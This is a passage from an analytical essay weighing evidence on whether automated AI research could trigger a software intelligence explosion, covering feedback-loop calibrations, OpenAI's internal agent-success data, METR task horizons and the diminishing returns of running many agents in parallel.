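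The loop strength exceeds 1 this way only if two generous assumptions both hold. If engineers' productivity only doubled over the 16 points, the loop strength would be 0.59 even with tenfold progress. This favours Naam's view that the loop strength is still below 1, but gives much less support to his conclusion that the loop is five to ten times too weak.

The last row concerns a problem with the value of 6.5. Many improvements in algorithms help large models much more than small ones, but the economists assume that an improvement is worth the same at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a small training run but four times as efficient in a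 run 100,000 times larger.

In such a case, some of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute, but self-sustaining acceleration has to work without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute allows. Automated research could then produce excellent algorithms that wouldn't raise capability until the company bought more chips.

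Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that compute does not grow enough in that time to distort the measurement much. That may be right about companies' internal figures, but the economists' 3-fold estimate comes from outside researchers, who compared models over a much longer period. On the other hand, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because compute kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed supply of chips could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

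### The assumption of steady growth

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The row on inference compute uses a more cautious figure, 100-fold growth in inference compute over a full year. Research effort then grows about 4.3-fold a year instead of threefold. If algorithms still improve only threefold a year, the return to research falls to 0.76 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. Cunningham and colleagues left this surge out because they did not know the spending shares, thought inference was probably still a small part of the total, and were using an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024.

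Their caution was sensible. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the return to research only while algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate. In the Jones model, where λ measures how much additional effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, the growth rate of A changes as follows:

proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

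Under steady growth the left side is zero, so the ratio of the growth rates equals λ/β, the true return to research. The ratio is below the true return when progress is speeding up, because the left side is then positive, and above it when progress is slowing down.

Suppose the true return is 1, with λ and β both 0.5. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, and the company then starts increasing its research effort ninefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency takes time to respond, so the measured return immediately drops to 0.5. It recovers to 0.75 after one year and 0.9 after two. Someone who measured the return in the first months would conclude that research had become half as productive, although neither λ nor β had changed.

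The fall to 0.76 in the table could be an error of this kind. It could also come from counting all the new inference as research effort, when much of it may achieve little. At OpenAI, for example, the number of experiments rose far less than token use. In either case, the recent boom in agents is poor evidence that the return to research has dropped.

Progress no longer appears to be steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. That was well before Claude Code and roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. The speed-up is therefore stronger evidence against the steady-growth assumption than for a strong feedback loop. METR's more recent assessment of Anthropic, from November, estimates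 that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR measured capability rather than algorithmic efficiency, so its estimate does not fit directly into the formula. But suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency has also doubled, from threefold to ninefold a year. The measured return would then be about 1.5 and the threshold about 10 percent, even with the faster growth of inference compute. A calibration that pairs 2026 research effort with 2024 algorithmic progress could miss such a change.

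### A loop that is getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening, and their 9 percent is an average over a period that began with almost no benefit from AI. If the fourfold gain came entirely from the last nine of the 16 ECI points, each of those nine raised research effort by just over 15 percent, enough to put the loop at the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, it would have to come from the last four or five points. How the gain was distributed matters more than the average for what happens next, but nobody has published data on it.

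Some of the evidence the economists cite points to larger recent gains. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if this all counted as an eightfold increase in research effort and was due to the same 16 points, each point would add 13 percent, still short of the threshold. Lines of code are also a weak measure of research. The comparison of decisions is closer to measuring the ability the loop needs, but it does not measure how much faster the research went.

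Their basic calibration also leaves out a second software loop, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. This loop adds to the total, so it could push a system over the threshold even if the main loop alone would not. A test by Cunningham and other researchers suggests this second loop is weak for now. They had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1 percent of additional speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

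Two of the economists, writing for METR, said the calibration was "very loose" and meant as a first draft. Naam's number rests on the same model, so the same caution applies to it. Companies could settle much of the disagreement by publishing what they spend on inference for research and how much compute they used to train their recent models. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomized trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. Its results would replace the surveys behind the 9 percent.

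## How much real research do AI agents get done?

Surveys like the one behind the 9 percent estimate record what engineers believe about their own speed. Companies' records of what their AI agents do are better evidence on the first step of the loop, from AI activity to useful research. OpenAI has been the most open with such records. It published a first set on 6 September 2026 and a second report, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. Both are relevant to the contrast Naam drew in October between a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher and a 1.6-fold rise in experiments.

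### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Most of the median researcher's rise to $600 of inference a day came late in the summer. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, described a chart showing daily use at about $150 in June and climbing steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October the median was $2,400 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A switch to more expensive models may account for some of that rise.

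Until June, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Fortune (2026) noted that a few people were comfortable directing many agents while most were still hesitant. A minority can therefore raise the average per researcher considerably.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs. Fewer researchers came to the office hours that several teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning still made up very little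 of the agents' output. People set the priorities, judged the results and decided what to scale up.

Based on this evidence, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

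### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

Taken at face value, Naam's two multiples imply very sharp diminishing returns. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase in experiments, the elasticity would be ln 1.6 ÷ ln 124, or about 0.1. Doubling the tokens would then produce only 7 percent more experiments.

However, the 124-fold increase is so large mainly because people did nearly all the work at the beginning of the year, and multiplying a negligible input by 124 need not add much to the total. Working time is a fairer basis. If an agent's hour counts the same as a person's, adding 3.1 agent-days to each human day increases total working time at most about fourfold. Assuming that the 1.6-fold rise in experiments covers the same months, the elasticity is at least ln 1.6 ÷ ln 4.1, or about one third. At that elasticity, doubling the effort would yield about 26 percent more experiments,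 so returns still diminish, but much less sharply.

The 1.6 figure also has problems. OpenAI tracks experiments per active experimenter, which presumably excludes staff who ran none. If agents enabled more staff to run experiments, the total number of experiments grew more than 1.6-fold. But OpenAI cautions that its compute supply has grown significantly since 2025, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

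Even an accurate count of experiments would be a poor measure of research, because compute limits how many a company can run. OpenAI's chips do not seem to sit idle. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to one type of training experiment on Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week, and experiments on other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power. When every chip is busy, better agents can increase the number of experiments only by making them smaller. They could still speed up research by choosing experiments more carefully or catching bugs before a run starts, but the count would not show this. It also would not show whether agents were launching many experiments from which nobody learns anything.

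Also, not every experiment is meant to make the next model more capable. Between January and September, work on safety and alignment grew more than any other research area that OpenAI tracked, partly because staff moved into it after a security incident in July.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures of activity, though many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

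The November report also covers a survey in which researchers said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median researcher chose 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. The headcount answer implies that a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them. How much agents add to research effort depends on the weight given to labour relative to compute. If labour counts for a third and compute for the rest, roughly in line with the cost estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the headcount answer implies that agents raise research effort by about 19 percent, and the compute answer implies about 27 percent.

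Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and some respondents may have compared the newest agents with older ones instead of with no agents at all. Still, these researchers work with agents every day, and their estimates of the agents' value are much closer to Naam's 1.6 than to his 124.

### How METR estimates a task horizon

Naam's other main evidence is the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 percent horizon is the human completion time at which its chance of success on the curve is 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may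 finish much sooner than a person would.

The curve is logistic, so the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Suppose the factor is 2 and a model succeeds at half of four-hour tasks, so its odds are 1 to 1. At two hours its odds are 2 to 1, and at one hour they are 4 to 1, which is a success rate of 80 percent. This model has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads both horizons off the same curve.

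The 80 percent horizon depends heavily on how steep the curve is. If the odds fell by a factor of only 1.5 with each doubling, the 50 percent horizon would still be four hours, but the 80 percent horizon would be 22 minutes.

Estimates for the best models are imprecise, because METR has few tasks hard enough for them. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 was released the following month, and METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the human times for long tasks are also more often guessed than measured. She works at METR and did not take the 12 hours literally. But by March, her January prediction of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year already seemed much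 too conservative to her.

### How often agents succeed at researchers' own tasks

OpenAI has collected comparable figures on real work. It had an AI system classify whether coding agents had succeeded in their sessions with researchers, excluding sessions with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed.

EconoTimes, citing the November data, reports that agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in March and 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. That is rapid improvement, but an agent that finishes about a third of day-long tasks by itself will not often finish one that takes several days. OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern therefore depends heavily on the words "under human direction". According to its September report, more than half of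 the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

Agents' success depends on the type of work as well as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The second figure is surprisingly low, since coding is among current models' strongest skills on benchmarks.

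OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability. The figures understate progress if researchers give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal task horizon. A logistic curve through the two October rates, each placed at the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50 percent at about 2.2 hours and 80 percent at about 16 minutes. The March rates give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50 percent figures are more reliable, because the 16-minute estimate is far below the shortest task in either band and would rise to 28 minutes if the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35.

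### Naam's comparison with benchmarks and forecasts

In November, Naam compared the internal horizons of OpenAI and Google with estimates based on ECI scores and with AI 2027, a well-known forecast from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has called METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam says influential forecasts of this kind predict that in 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take a person years.

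The table gives his ratios, all at 80 percent success.

| Source of the expected horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI-based estimate for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's success rates imply a horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to 12, so Naam's internal figure for the company looks sound. If he used the same internal figures throughout, the estimates for the matching models are between six and seven hours.

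The ratios of 33 and 41 are the most informative because they compare each company's research with a benchmark estimate for the same model. The ratios in the last row use the best models available anywhere. The 26.7 hours at 80 percent success is far longer than METR's January suite could measure with any confidence. AI 2027 is a forecast, so the ratios of 111 and 114 are evidence against that scenario, not against METR's measurements.

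Google DeepMind's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), had reached a compatible conclusion in October. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. This fits Naam's view of the first step in the loop, although METR's November study of Anthropic suggests otherwise.

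### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections from critics: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the ECI has some merit. Converting a general score into a task length is indirect, and because horizons grow exponentially as scores rise, a small error in the score becomes a large error in hours. But the gap can be checked without the ECI. METR tested Opus 4.6 directly and put its 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours, while OpenAI's success rates in October imply 2.2 hours. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is more than twice as long, and Opus 4.6 was already eight months old in October.

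Newer models would have widened this difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart, which would have brought the benchmark horizon to 48 hours by October. Doubling every six months, slightly faster than the trend Cotra reports for 2019 to 2025, would have brought it to about 30 hours. At these rates, the benchmark horizon would be roughly 14 to 22 times OpenAI's internal one, a smaller gap than Naam found at 80 percent success but still a very large one.

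The objection about Anthropic is harder to settle because the company has not published comparable data. Its internal horizon could well be longer than OpenAI's. But a more capable model would also have a higher ECI score, and so a longer benchmark estimate, which would leave the ratio much the same. Naam's criticism would not apply to Anthropic only if the company were far better than its rivals at getting research out of a model with a given score. That is possible if, for instance, its researchers have better tools for directing agents.

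Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as fixing a bug that does not exist or getting a mistaken idea to work. METR's suite consists of tasks that people have completed, so a perfect model could score 100 percent. If a fifth of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed at only 80 percent of them, and an ordinary agent would succeed at less than 80 percent, however short the tasks were.

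One can correct for this by dividing OpenAI's success rates by the share of tasks that are possible and refitting the curve. The table shows the resulting 80 percent horizon for the possible tasks, assuming that impossible tasks are equally common at every length.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80 percent horizon in March | 80 percent horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
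| A fifth | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Half | 51 minutes | 4.5 hours |

Impossible tasks do not explain the gap. Even if half the tasks were impossible, which is implausibly many, the October horizon would still be shorter than the six or seven hours that the ECI implies.

Failures that have little to do with a task's length could explain why OpenAI's horizon has grown so slowly. Naam argues that the gap is getting wider, because the company's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Without a correction, the horizon in the table rises by only about 30 percent in seven months. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, correcting for them makes the horizon more than double over the same period, which is close to the long-run trend on METR's benchmark. Correcting for unclear requests and broken servers would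 have a similar effect.

The 50 percent horizon, which is less sensitive to such failures, grew about 2.6-fold between March and October even without any correction, doubling roughly every five months. Naam therefore has good evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, but his claim that the gap is widening depends largely on using the 80 percent horizon.

### Why research is harder than the benchmarks

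METR (2026) described this problem in July, before Naam published his comparison. It wrote that benchmarks for AI research often use problems unlike those at the frontier. An agent might do well on a textbook or toy problem but be unable to contribute to an algorithm that experts have already optimized heavily. Most of these benchmarks also lack a human baseline, or have one only for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours, so it is unclear how an agent would compare with a researcher who had months.

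Part of the gap may also come from how people measure task length. A researcher who knows OpenAI's code can fix a fault in it much faster than an equally skilled outsider. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an insider, a task that it counts as one hour might count as several in METR's suite. The internal horizon would then look shorter even if the agent performed identically on both. An insider's advantage could plausibly explain a factor of a few, but hardly the full factor of 33.

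The more important difference is how easy the work is to check. Reinforcement learning has worked very well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer. It is much harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because success is ill-defined and may take months to appear. Patel's forecast of a sudden leap relies on AI research being checkable in the same way as mathematics. That is true of some tasks, such as making a training run faster, but less true of choosing what to train.

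METR began to test such judgment in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

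Models have improved even at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated their designs as clearly below the bar, whereas newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". METR's staff design evaluations as part of their job, so the task is closer to AI research than most benchmark problems are. But a handful of subjective ratings cannot support a trend line like the one for coding, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

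OpenAI also acknowledges the gap. It reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

### How much a failed task costs

An 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes may sound as if agents were useless for anything longer. Whether they are depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose a researcher could do a task in T hours, and an agent succeeds at it with probability p. The researcher spends c hours checking the result and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The expected time is:

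c + (1 − p) × T

Delegating saves time whenever p is greater than c/T. For a six-hour task at October's 35 percent success rate, the expected time is 4.4 hours if checking takes half an hour, a saving of about a quarter. If checking takes three hours, the expected time rises to 6.9 hours, which is longer than the researcher would take working alone.

The same agent can therefore help a lot with code that has good tests but slow down an analysis that someone has to redo to trust it. The calculation also leaves out partial successes. An agent that gets stuck in the fourth hour of a task may need only a few minutes of advice, which OpenAI would record as a human intervention even though the researcher saved most of a day. Success without intervention therefore understates how much agents help the people who work with them. It is a better measure of how close research is to running without people,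 since nobody would be there to give advice.

The feedback loop depends on how much total research effort rises, and that increasingly depends on the work that is hardest to delegate. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a larger share of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. If choosing directions and judging results fills two fifths of a researcher's week, agents that did everything else instantly and perfectly would make that researcher at most 2.5 times as productive. To exceed that limit, agents would have to improve at judgment, and METR's staff have yet to see a design from an agent that they would use.

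## Does running many agents in parallel solve harder problems?

An AI company can run a million copies of its best agent even if that agent fails most day-long research tasks. Models of an intelligence explosion rely heavily on such copies. In October, Naam argued that the copies add speed, since a large team gets through many problems sooner, but much less intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He writes that the gains on harder problems "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate", and he ranks them among the steepest diminishing returns he has examined.

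Naam summarises his case in two charts, which compare the gains from parallel agents in real experiments with the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. One chart goes up to 100 agents and the other to a billion, where the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the experimental ones. Naam had to extrapolate the experimental curves very far to reach a billion, and he admits that he has less data than he would like.

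Additional agents can help with a hard problem by each trying it independently, voting on the answer, dividing up the work or learning from one another. Returns diminish in every case, but for different reasons.

### Independent attempts

Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability p each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

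1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten agents succeed about 10 percent of the time, 100 agents 63 percent and 500 agents more than 99 percent. Running many copies can therefore make success very likely on a problem that a single agent nearly always fails. But one agent that tried 500 times in a row would be just as likely to succeed and would only take longer, so this gain still fits Naam's description of parallel agents as a way to save time.

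If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a team needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success. That is 69 attempts if p is 1 percent and about 6,900 if p is one in 10,000. If each step up in difficulty makes success ten times rarer, the team needs ten times as many agents, so a million agents can go only six steps further than one agent can. If p is zero, perhaps because the solution needs an idea that the model cannot produce, adding agents doesn't help.

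Problems that need many insights are harder still. Suppose a solution needs ten, and an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding each. An agent that has to find all ten in a single attempt would succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, and running a million agents would make no practical difference. But if agents can recognise each insight when they find it, they can share it and start from there. A single agent would then need about 1,000 attempts, 100 for each insight. A team of 100 agents would need about 16 rounds, and a team of a million would need ten.

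In this example, 100 agents work 63 times as fast as one. A million agents work only 1.6 times as fast as 100, because each insight takes at least one round no matter how many agents look for it.

### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one agent has the right answer, which is of little use if nobody can tell which agent that is. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs line by line can identify correct answers almost perfectly, but most fields have no check that reliable.

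If a checker accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, and each agent's chance of being right, p, is 1 percent, then only 17 percent of the accepted answers are right. Adding agents does not change that share. A checker that accepts only 1 in 1,000 wrong answers raises it to 91 percent, but on a harder problem, where p is 0.01 percent, the share falls to 9 percent even with this stricter checker. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers as well as more agents.

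In AI research, checking an idea often requires an experiment. A million agents could write a million ideas for training a better model fairly cheaply, but testing them all would take far more chips. Small experiments are cheaper, but some ideas that work in them stop working in larger models.

When there is no way to check an answer, the agents can vote on it. This works well if wrong answers vary more than right ones. If 30 percent of agents give the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 5 percent, a large vote will pick the right one, even though most agents are wrong. But if 40 percent of agents make the same mistake, a large vote will pick that mistake. A group of ten might still choose the right answer by luck, which practically never happens with 1,000. Adding voters therefore doesn't improve the team's answers to hard problems with a tempting wrong answer, though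 it does make the team more confident in them.

### Shared mistakes

Copies of the same model tend to go wrong in the same way. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. When n agents each estimate a quantity, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

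Even a weak correlation between agents greatly reduces the benefit of adding more. If the correlation r is 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, 100 agents to 9.2, and a million to about 10. The total can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case.

This formula applies to averages, but shared weaknesses also limit independent attempts. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 1 percent, as in the earlier example, but 100 agents now solve 43 percent of the problems instead of 63 percent, and a million agents solve only half.

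Nobody has published a value of r for AI research, but there is evidence that copies behave very similarly. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started on the same software project at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. This means at least 35 percent of all possible pairs of agents made the same choice, even though the range of possible names was practically unlimited. Agents also made similar choices on matters less trivial than a name. When the researchers asked a team of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

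Copies that think alike can also interfere with each other. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Researchers who share a fixed supply of chips have a similar problem, although a company would presumably give its agents a scheduler.

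Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. A developer can also give its agents different instructions or mix several models. But this variety does not help if the team then discards the unusual ideas. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that when they blended the answers of several models in an earlier test, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

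### Work that has to happen in order

Agents can also divide a problem between them, but some steps have to wait for others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the consequence in 1967, for computers with many processors. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n workers split the rest evenly, the speed-up is:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

The blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies this rule to AI agents. If 5 percent of a task is sequential, the task can run at most 20 times as fast, however many agents work on it. Twenty agents make it about 10 times as fast and 100 agents about 17 times, so agents beyond that add little.

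Much of AI research is sequential, because researchers usually build on the best method they have found so far. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this kind of search. Each step is a variant of an earlier training method, sometimes combined with others, and an agent cannot begin a step until all the steps it builds on are complete. Chai fitted the pattern of connections between steps to two real searches by AI systems for better training methods, one for language models and one for image generators.

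A typical search in the simulation has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Steps take longer as the search gets deeper, from one unit of time at the start to ten in the last layer. The share of variants that improve on the method they came from also falls, from about five in six near the start to about one in three in the last layer.

These figures imply a limit like the one in Amdahl's law. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time to complete every step, and a chain of steps from the first layer to the last takes about 94, so no number of agents could finish the search much more than 30 times as fast. They also could not skip most of the chain, because the best method in the real language-model search lay 94 percent of the way down. The exact limit depends on the assumed time per step, but there will be a limit in any search where the best results build on long chains of earlier results.

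A company could also run several separate searches and keep the best result. In Chai's simulation, about one search in six finds a method worth at least 0.95, on a scale where 1 marks the top tenth of searches. The best of six independent searches would reach that level about two thirds of the time, and the best of 20 would reach it 97 percent of the time. After that, more searches can add little on this scale, because Chai counts every value above 1 as 1.

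Naam writes that how well agents work in parallel may depend on the structure of machine learning problems, which would make the limit hard to remove with better models. But a faster model would shorten each sequential step, so progress could still speed up without more agents.

### How explosion models count researchers

Models of an intelligence explosion include a penalty for parallel work, which economists call "stepping on toes". In the Jones model, the penalty is the exponent λ on research labour, so n researchers count as n^λ. If λ is 0.5, a million researchers count as a thousand. The result is very sensitive to λ.

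| λ | Effect of ten times as many researchers | What a million researchers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 63 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 16,000 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000,000 |

Some of the best-known estimates don't assume a value for λ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software is improving with how fast research effort must grow to produce those improvements. The comparison gives the return to research, λ/β, as a single number, as does the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues.

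These estimates therefore already include the penalty for parallel work. If people get in each other's way, a given number of researchers make slower progress, which lowers the measured return. Naam cannot count that loss again on top of his finding that the software loop is five to ten times too weak. His argument about parallel work strengthens his case only if agents work in parallel less well than people did, or if the losses become much worse in larger teams. If the exponent for agents were half the human one, a fully automated loop would be half as strong, for example 0.6 instead of 1.2.

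The value of λ matters more for the pace of an explosion. If automation suddenly provided a million times as many researchers, algorithms would at first improve 63 times as fast if λ was 0.3, but 16,000 times as fast if it was 0.7. Trammell objects to these models because neither exponent limits how much a company can gain at once by adding researchers. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, but considers the usual evidence for it, and especially for its timing, incomplete.

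The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for AI agents directly, as Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*. Ord compared a team of agents with a single agent that reaches the same performance by using more tokens. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as the single agent, so each member used about half as many and the team could in theory finish in half the time. That corresponds to a λ of 0.5. More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which implies a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

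Ord agrees with Naam that the main reason to use a team is speed, but he draws the opposite conclusion about an intelligence explosion. He had hoped λ would be lower for AI agents than it turned out to be, because a lower λ would have made an explosion less likely.

Speed and intelligence are also harder to separate than Naam's contrast suggests. If λ stayed at 0.5 for a million agents, they could finish in five weeks what would take one agent 100 years, using a thousand times as many tokens. Nobody would wait 100 years for a single agent, so in practice the team could solve problems that were previously out of reach. But the comparison also supports Naam, because a team that is merely equivalent to a longer-running agent would not solve a problem that one agent could never solve however long it worked. And an exponent from small teams may not hold for a million agents, because shared errors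 and sequential work limit the gains from adding more.

### Why the charts show such a large gap

Naam's billion-agent chart is hard to interpret because its vertical scale measures each curve in units of that curve's own gain from one to ten agents. The table shows how several simple curves would look on this scale.

| Curve | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion model with λ = 0.7 | 6.0 | about 500,000 |
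| Explosion model with λ = 0.5 | 4.2 | about 15,000 |
| Every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Chance of solving a problem, 1% per attempt | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| Chance of solving a problem, 20% per attempt | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so its curve has to flatten even if the agents work together perfectly. The number of effective researchers in an explosion model has no such limit. A chart that plots both on the same scale will therefore show an enormous gap at a billion agents, whatever the experiments found. At 100 agents, the curve for the harder problem, which each attempt has a 1 percent chance of solving, is above both explosion models.

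This weakens the billion-agent chart as evidence against explosion models, but it does not show that the models' curves are correct. Nobody has seen a million researchers do the work of a thousand on a single AI problem, let alone a billion do the work of 30,000. A better test would measure, as Ord did, how much single-agent work teams of different sizes replace, using problems hard enough that no team reaches the maximum score.

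### What happens in real teams

Whether running agents in parallel helps depends on the task. Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) reports on a 2026 study in which teams of agents did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on some tasks and 70 percent worse on others. Teams were much less likely to help once a single agent scored above about 45 percent. This counts somewhat against Naam's argument, since it suggests that teams help most where a single agent usually fails. But those tasks may be the easiest to divide into parts, and the article concludes that independent and useful lines of exploration matter more than the number of agents.

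Agent teams also amplified errors, by up to 17.2 times when the agents worked independently and by about 4.4 times when a central agent checked their work. But checking adds to the sequential part of the work, because every result has to pass through the central agent.

Anthropic varied the number of agents from 10 to 80 and gave each team 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Agents had their own virtual machines and shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models with three kinds of instructions. The first only told the agents to form teams, the second assigned roles such as programmer or play tester, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive.

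As the teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the game. The drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these teams proposed 876 and 980 changes and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only the Sonnet 5 teams both shared code and merged most of their changes.

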